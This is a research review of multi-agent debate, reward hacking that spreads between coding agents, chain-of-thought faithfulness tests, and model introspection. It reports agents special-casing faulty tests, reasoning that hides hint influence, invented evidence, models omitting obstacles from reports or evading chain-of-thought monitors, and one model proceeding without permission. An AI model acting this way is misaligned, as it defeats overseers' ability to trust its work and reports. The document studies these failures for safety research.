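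Models also have less reason to change their answers to opinion questions. A mistake in a calculation can rule out an answer, but a weak argument for an opinion doesn't show that the opinion is wrong. On one question, Inkling and a GPT-5.6 model both completely disagreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The GPT model then objected to two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the objections and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer.

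Stating an answer also seems to commit a model to it. Qwen3.8-27B gave its eventual choice a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question, and 93.0% once its own answer was in the context. After that, the probability barely moved, even when a peer objected. This effect can't explain the whole contrast with factual questions, because the GPT-4o agents started from an earlier answer too. Differences between the models may also contribute, since neither paper tested the same models on both kinds of question.

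Agents rarely changed their opinions, and when they did, it was usually after an explicit concession. GPT-5.6 models in all-GPT pairs switched every time they strongly agreed with a peer's objection, while models in mixed pairs switched in 55% of such cases. Each figure comes from 20 turns or fewer. In one example, the peer had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the model had not considered. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools, since models that share a prompt and much of their knowledge seldom give each other new information.

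### Telling good reasons from bad

A peer's reasoning strongly influences agents, so debate works best when they can tell a sound argument from an unsound one. Hao and colleagues tested whether agents can do this by showing each agent a correct answer, presented as its own earlier answer, and then a message in which a single peer gave a wrong answer. They wrote each message in four versions and counted how often the agent adopted the wrong answer.

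| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o was more likely to adopt the wrong answer when the peer added text with no relevant argument, while DeepSeek was less likely to. All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when the peer gave a plausible but wrong argument. The rates are much higher than in an ordinary debate because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The longer messages may also have had more influence simply because of their length.

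*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested teams of agents on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies can do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. They discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right role more than 97% of the time. Among agents that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%.

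Wu and colleagues attribute the low correction rates to pressure from the majority. Another explanation is that mistakes shared by several agents tend to be hard to notice. Comparing these agents with agents working alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

DeepSeek-R1 also rated the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended with the right answer more than 90% of the time, while agents that did not were usually right less than 55% of the time. The weaker models were worse at recognising good arguments. These results are only weak evidence that good judgment makes debate work, because R1 may have given arguments high ratings for reaching the right conclusion. If so, agents that followed them would be right more often anyway.

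The debates did produce large gains over the agents' first answers. On puzzles with four characters, the share that individual agents solved rose from 35% to 77%. But the agents had also worked through the puzzle again one character at a time, which might have helped even without discussion.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested debates among three agents, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found more harm than benefit. On CommonSenseQA, the vote after debate was less accurate than the vote before it for all ten combinations, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was less accurate for seven, but on GSM8K it was more accurate for six. Overall, agents changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

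Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it, but this did not reduce the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones. Telling a model to be correct doesn't help it work out which answer is correct. Peers may not have caused all of the losses, since self-review alone lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA.

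Debate can work much better with stronger and more varied agents. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2026) paired two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and the other criticised its reasoning. If they disagreed, they argued for up to two more turns. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for R1. Disagreements ended in a correction far more often than in a new error.

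One question gave a correlation of −0.66 between talent and hard work among students at elite institutions and asked whether talent affected how hard they worked. R1 answered yes because the correlation was strong. Qwen3 replied that either quality could get a student admitted, so the less talented students who got in would tend to work harder, even if neither quality affected the other. R1 then correctly changed its answer to no.

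The yes/no format made corrections easier because when two models disagree on such a question, one of them must be right. By contrast, about half of the stable GPT-4o agents with wrong answers had no correct peer to learn from. Vamosi also had no control in which each model reconsidered alone, so some of the gains may have come from self-correction. The models were more likely to switch when their opponent was more confident, even though they were generally about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

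### Cheating that spreads between agents

Peers can also influence whether an agent follows its instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to suit a particular one. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent could, for example, write code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

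Agents in a team could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, the record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it failed. In teams using GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the record, because some problems are easier to cheat on, and agents working on those are more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat themselves. To avoid this, Vaid also controlled what the record contained. When the record contained no cheat, 44% of Luna agents cheated, along with 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents. Adding a single accepted cheat raised those shares to 96%, 58% and 86% respectively. The effect is still very large, but many Luna agents cheated without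 an example, partly because the instructions told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when the instructions included that sentence, whereas only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the instructions left it out.

Agents might copy a teammate's cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. Evidence supports both explanations. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, but Vaid rightly gives more weight to the experiments that changed the label, since written reasons can omit the real cause.

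Permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied code that the record marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. An agent in a debate might adopt a peer's answer because it believes the answer is right, but these agents copied code that their instructions prohibited.

Agents were also more likely to copy a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). Batra and colleagues found that agents preferred their own text, but this result suggests that the preference may not extend from answers to actions.

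Warnings reduced cheating, but they were less effective once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted. When the record did not label the cheat, a chat message from an honest agent naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18. After the record had labelled it as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network was set to cheat in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the later share was 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the other agents cheated, so whether a cheat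 spreads depends on the task.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside these controlled tests, where its causes are harder to identify. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. It points out that the agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have influenced them less than it seemed. Vaid avoids this problem by deciding what each agent sees.

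Opposition to cheating can spread as well. The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. Some found a way to fool the grading program and shared it through a common library and private messages. Others used the same channels to expose fraudulent proofs, warn other agents and organise boycotts.

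Models also differ in how readily they copy a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so it evidently detected the problem but still did not copy the cheat. That result may not hold for other versions or settings. Vaid cites a 2026 experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

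## What a written rationale reveals about the decision

Nobody has an independent record of why a model made a decision, so researchers can't directly check a rationale such as the reasons Vaid's agents gave for cheating. Instead, they change the prompt or the chain of thought, measure the effect on the answer, and check whether the rationale accounts for that effect.

### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts. In one version, the position of the right answer followed a pattern across the worked examples. The models' answers shifted towards the option the pattern favoured, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

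Later versions usually follow these steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. If it switches to that option, the researchers count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of cases in which the chain mentions the hint, out of those where the hint influenced the answer. A low score means the chains often leave out something that changed the answer. A high score is less informative, since a chain can mention the hint and still misdescribe the rest of the reasoning. The test also covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant.

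*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

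*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises these results and repeats the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The models answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, and text hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases. Young scored the chains of thought in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint. In the other, a program accepted any chain containing a phrase typical of the hint, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to three other models for a vote.

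| Hint in favour of the wrong option | Cases | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, phrases and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
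| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. A chain might mention the professor's view and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. The program would count that chain as acknowledging the hint, but the Claude judge might not, because the argument does not appear to depend on the professor. Young suggests that models tend not to acknowledge deferring to authority but readily point out rule-breaking. The Claude judge's scores fit that explanation, but the program ranks the professor hint as the most acknowledged.

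The Claude judge's scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. Newer models scored higher than older ones in DeepSeek and Qwen, the only two families where Young could compare them, but two comparisons are weak evidence of a trend.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. Even rankings within one paper can depend on the scoring method. Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh place with the Claude judge to first with the other method, and OLMo-3.1-32B falls from third to ninth, although Young describes the rankings as stable.

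The scores also don't measure how often a model follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of the hints that changed its answer and Seed-1.6-Flash only 39.7%, but hints changed Qwen's answer about twice as often. As a result, for both models, a hint changed the answer without being acknowledged in the chain of thought on roughly 14% of all hinted questions.

### The chain and the final answer

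Most users see a model's final answer but not its raw chain of thought. Young searched both texts for hint-related keywords and found them, on average, in about 87.5% of chains but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the averages to Yüksel and colleagues, but they come from Young's paper.

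*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper by the same author, analyzes 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. Hint-related keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of these cases, only in the final answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%.

The experiment does not establish Young's conclusion that models suppress what they have recognised, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. A model with no tendency to conceal the hint would still leave it out of a short answer that gives an option and one supporting fact. Keyword matching also can't distinguish a chain of thought that relies on a hint from one that mentions and dismisses it. The results do show that someone who reads only final answers will miss most of the available evidence of such influences.

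### Cutting the chain short or inserting an error

Another kind of test changes the chain of thought instead of the prompt. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chains after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. If the answer after one sentence matches the answer after the full chain, the remaining sentences did not change it.

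Lanham and colleagues also inserted errors into the model's written reasoning. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population owned at least one television, and 24% of those owned at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and correctly reached 7.2%. When the researchers replaced 24% with 20% and let the model continue, it arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the written calculation had affected its answer.

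Both tests used a model with 175 billion parameters. The table gives results for four of the eight sets of questions. A dependence score of 0 means the change never altered the answer, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the chain.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Dependence, chain cut short | Dependence, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
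| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On LogiQA, the chain of thought often determined the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a chain of thought can affect the answer without being useful.

These tests measure whether the answer depends on the chain, which is only part of faithfulness. A chain that affects the answer may still leave out other influences, and one that doesn't may still be accurate, as when a model recalls a fact immediately and then explains it correctly. Lanham and colleagues make this point themselves.

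Inserting an error also has a weakness with newer models, because the model writes the rest of the chain itself and may notice the mistake, correct it and return to its original answer. The test would count that as ignoring the chain, although the model had to use the text to find the error. Reasoning models, which write many such checks, could score as less faithful than they are. Cutting the chain avoids this problem, and Batra and colleagues used a similar method to find out when debating agents had settled on an answer.

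### Comparing reasons for opposite answers

If a model gives opposite answers to the same question, its reasons should presumably differ too. Jeripity Venkata tested this on eight models with 200 factual questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a wrong answer. The eight models include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice, because each ran with and without its thinking mode.

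The comparison used the obscure questions and two prompts. One contained the model's own earlier answer, followed by a user message presenting a document that contradicted it. The other contained an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

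Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the rationales, then measured how similar the remaining text was. The measure converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. A score of 1 means the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

| Pairs of rationales | Average similarity |
|---|---|
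| Same question, same decision | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite decisions | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

Pairs of rationales with opposite decisions were 96% as similar as pairs with the same decision (0.784 versus 0.817). In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the document called him a politician. Both rationales described him as a Japanese astronomer and guitar teacher who co-discovered the comet Ikeya-Seki. In one, the model then conceded that another man of the same name might be a politician, while in the other it rejected the document's claim.

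GPT-4o was the exception. Its similarity fell by 0.132 when its decision changed, a clear drop even with only 12 such pairs. Under one prompt it cited specific facts, such as a person's birthplace, and under the other it said it had no specific knowledge. The other seven set-ups showed no statistically reliable difference, but each had only 3 to 13 pairs, too few to rule one out.

The 96% figure is weaker evidence against rationales than it seems. The models were choosing between their own knowledge and a document, so the reason for a decision is often which source the model trusted. Jeripity Venkata removed the phrases that would state this reason. A model's knowledge about Seki should also stay the same whether or not it accepts the document. Still, the comparison shows that a long list of relevant facts can accompany either answer equally well, so a reader can learn little from the list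 alone about why the model chose one.

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after writing their reasons and before answering. On obscure questions, they were slightly more confident when they had known the fact beforehand (a correlation of 0.134), and more likely to follow the document when they were less confident. Confidence on these questions was not related to how well known the subject was, so the ratings gave some indication of whether a model knew the particular fact.

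Jeripity Venkata therefore advises people to monitor expressed confidence instead of arguments. That goes too far, because a correlation of 0.134 accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Gemini rated its confidence at 5 in 91% of responses. For Claude, confidence and decisions were unrelated when all prompts were combined. The models wrote the rating after their reasons, so the rating may also reflect those reasons.

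Some rationales contained invented evidence. When the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, where none exists. Llama claimed independent knowledge of a false answer in an estimated 9% of the cases in which it followed the document. A reader can catch invented evidence by checking it, without knowing how the model reached its decision.

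### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count an incomplete explanation as unfaithful. A model's computation involves too many small influences for a short text to list. A chain of thought might accurately describe part of it and leave out the hint.

In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint, which reproduced the usual result. Replacing those chains with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the chains had influenced at least some of the answers.

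Next, they measured how much of a hint's effect passes through a chain that never mentions it. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer when the model has question $x$ and chain $c$ in its context. The hinted question is $x_h$, and $c_h$ is the chain that the model wrote after reading it. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h,c)-p(x,c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

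Adding the hint while keeping the original chain of thought measures the direct effect. Removing the hint and giving the model the chain it wrote with the hint present measures the indirect effect. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect.

This is good evidence against the view that such chains merely justify an answer the model has already fixed, but weaker evidence that they inform the reader. Suppose a model reads that a professor favours option C and writes a one-sided argument for C without mentioning the professor. The argument could raise the probability of C even with the hint removed, producing a large indirect effect, but a reader still wouldn't learn that the hint led the model to argue for C.

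Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ chains that reach the hinted answer mention it, that chance is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint about 90% of the time. The paper takes the increase over a single chain as a sign that single chains are incomplete. But this measure can never fall as chains are added, and it rises quickly even when mentions are rare. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include at least one mention about 90% of the time. Someone monitoring a model usually has only one chain to read.

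For the small models, taking more samples made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or a visual mark beside an option. Zaman and Srivastava reasonably conclude that the kind of hint affects whether a model can disclose it at all. Their judge was unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the tests that alter the chain or the model on only the chains that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

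Models may also fail to mention errors that they could recognise. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined chains that reached an answer through a plainly illogical step, although the prompt contained no planted hint. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised the faulty step in all 13 questions where people had confirmed one. It also raised false alarms on 40 of the other 56 questions, which weakens the evidence that it can recognise such errors. Recognising an error later also doesn't prove that the model noticed it while writing the chain.

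### When the answer needs the chain

The strongest reason to trust a chain of thought is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without one. If a model has to write down intermediate results and use them, the text contains at least part of the computation, so it can't be purely an explanation added afterwards. A person can then check the steps that the answer depends on.

Lanham and colleagues tested this with addition problems, varying the difficulty by using from two to sixteen numbers. For a given model size, the chain changed the answer more often as the sums got longer. Larger models depended on it less for the same sums. On seven of the eight sets of ordinary questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

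Whether a problem is hard enough to need a written chain of reasoning therefore depends on the model, and fewer problems need one as models improve. According to the newsletter Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any reasoning, solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour.

The need for written reasoning also applies only to the steps that the model could not do without it. An agent may need a long chain to write a program but no written reasoning to decide to copy a teammate's cheat. The chain could then detail how the agent built the program but omit why it copied the cheat. A chain can also contain many sentences that the answer does not need, even on a hard problem, because most of the checks in a reasoning model's chain confirm an answer it already has.

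An incomplete chain can still be more useful for monitoring than an answer alone. In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1's chains acknowledged about three quarters of the influences. But a chain that contains nothing suspicious gives much less reason for confidence, because an unacknowledged influence would look the same as no influence.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Another approach tests whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, a reader should expect its diagnosis to change for a much younger patient. This test requires no planted hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests are becoming less informative because newer models seldom follow the hints. The models in Young's study still followed them often, but hint tests may be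 less informative for the strongest commercial models.

Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets, including medical records, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. A model made a yes/no decision about one case and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision on a similar case that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the gain is

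$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, the gain is 8/25, or 32% of the possible improvement.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explanations raised the accuracy of predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a gain of 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations for users. The gain was largest for diabetes diagnoses, at 42.8%, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

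Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor would achieve a gain of only 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

An explanation can help predict a model's behavior without describing how the model reached its decision. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The original explanations were better for every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7%, about nine tenths as much, with another model's. Most of the predictive value seems to come from reasons that any capable model could infer from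 the case and the decision. The remainder may come from the model's reasoning text or from access to its own states.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men. The first explanation was clear and coherent, but GPT-5.2 could not have followed the stated principle in both cases.

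This method shows whether explanations help predict, on average, decisions close to the ones they explain. It doesn't guarantee that any one explanation is accurate. All the main tests involved a choice between two options, and the predictors were language models, so people might benefit more or less from the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both human participants and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

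### What agents leave out of their reports

When an agent finishes a long task, its user may read only a short report of what it did. That report can mislead even if every statement in it is true. For example, an agent that could not open a file might complete the rest of an analysis and describe that work accurately without mentioning the file.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to their system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

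OpenAI had already decided not to release an earlier model, partly because it reported its own actions inaccurately. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately which actions it had performed and sometimes continued with a task without asking permission. Training had made it more persistent on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour.

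These omissions are easier to detect than an unmentioned hint. To find out whether a professor's opinion changed an answer, researchers have to ask the question again without the opinion. A failed attempt to open a file leaves an error message in the trace, so a reviewer or a program can compare the trace with the report. That comparison can show that the agent received the error and did not report it, but not why. Someone also has to keep the trace and check it, which a user who reads only the report can't do.

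## Whether models can observe their own states

A trace can show whether an agent received an error message, but it may contain no record of how sure the agent was. Suppose a model has solved the gem problem, and when a user asks which step it was least sure about, it names step 3, where it counted the emeralds. If step 3 reads "280, or maybe 245", the model can learn this by rereading the text, as anyone else could. If step 3 says only "280", the model would need another source of information to know that it had nearly written 245. The obvious candidate is its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token.

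### Three definitions applied to one sentence

Suppose the model gave 280 a probability of 55% and 245 a probability of 45% when it wrote step 3. The sentence "I was unsure about step 3" is then true, but definitions of introspection differ on what else is necessary for it to count as introspection.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection as requiring privileged access: a model must correctly report a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not report correctly. If a model is asked which step gave it trouble, and the transcript contains the words "or maybe 245" at that step, the stronger model could give the same answer, so the first model's report doesn't count. It would count if the transcript gave no sign of doubt and other models could not guess the step.

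In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's report of an internal state as introspection if the report is accurate and the state helped cause it. The state can influence the report through visible text. For example, if a model's uncertainty made it write "or maybe 245", and it later read those words and reported doubt, that report would count as introspection.

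In Comșa and Shanahan's example, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random sampling is, was high or low. It wrote a plain fact at the low temperature and something much stranger at the high one, and it judged correctly both times. They accept this as minimal introspection. They reject Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem, which included reading the poem aloud several times, because the model was probably imitating human writers.

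In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues objected to the temperature example. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), they found that the model's reports followed the style of its text rather than the actual temperature setting, and that another model reading the same text was just as accurate.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines introspection as accurate beliefs about one's own policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of each output $a$ given the text so far $s$. The model must compute a property of this policy directly, without writing out its reasoning. The model's uncertainty about step 3 is one such property, since 45% of reruns from that point would give 245. A model could satisfy this definition by knowing that such steps are hard for most models, so the paper also checks whether other models can predict the same property.

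Privileged access is the most useful test for someone deciding whether to question a model or just read its trace, because it shows whether the model's answer adds information that the trace doesn't contain.

### Predicting its own behaviour

Binder and colleagues asked models what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, a model had to predict the second character it would output if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer was "u". It had to answer without a chain of thought, so it could not write the continuation first and read off the letter.

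Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both models then predicted the first model's behaviour on new sets of prompts.

| Model to predict | Its own predictions | Other model's predictions |
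|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data did not help much with predicting the other model. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

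One possible explanation is that the models simulate themselves, computing the word they would write and then the property they were asked about, before producing any text. This would explain why they failed on long outputs. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting when a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama (74.5% and 76.5%). An agent in a debate would need this kind of self-knowledge to anticipate its own conformity.

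Self-prediction may also require no awareness of an internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense needs a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of the model's representations. A model that predicts the second letter of its own answer by computing "Fuji" and then "u" has only used its ordinary ability to continue a sentence.

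The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of self-knowledge. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a test in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

### Predicting a decision before reasoning

Naphade and colleagues looked for a self-prediction advantage without fine-tuning. Their benchmark has 796 items in four tasks:

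- predicting a particular word of a reply the model has not yet written
- predicting its own decision on an ethical dilemma after a chain of thought
- identifying which of several similar prompts produced a given reply
- writing clues from which a fresh copy of the model must guess a secret word.

Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The clue game provides little evidence because nearly every model scored above 90% and a good clue would help any reader.

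The dilemma task matters most for reasoning models, because it concerns a decision at the end of a long output. GPT-5.2 gave probabilities for two actions in three ways: after reasoning, immediately, and immediately but as a prediction of what it would decide after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues compared the reasoned probabilities $p$ with each of the quick ones $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

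The score is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the reasoned probabilities are 70% and 30%, an immediate answer of 95% and 5% scores 0.32, and a prediction of 80% and 20% scores 0.03. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate answers were.

Naphade and colleagues consider this definitive evidence that models have access to their later decisions, but there are simpler explanations. As the example shows, a model could do better just by being less extreme. Asking a model to predict a careful decision may also prompt a more careful answer. This second explanation fits their analysis of Qwen3-32B, which spread its attention over more of the prompt when asked for a prediction. They suggest this led to a broader analysis of the dilemma. A test of self-knowledge would compare GPT-5.2's predictions of its own decisions with another model's predictions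 of them, but they don't list GPT-5.2 among the models in their cross-model comparison.

### Inserting a concept into the activations

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Record the activations when the prompt is "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector $v$ that represents bread.
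2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, add the vector to the activations $h$ at one layer of the network while the model answers, with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the concept's name, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model injected with the concept of bread tends to write about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

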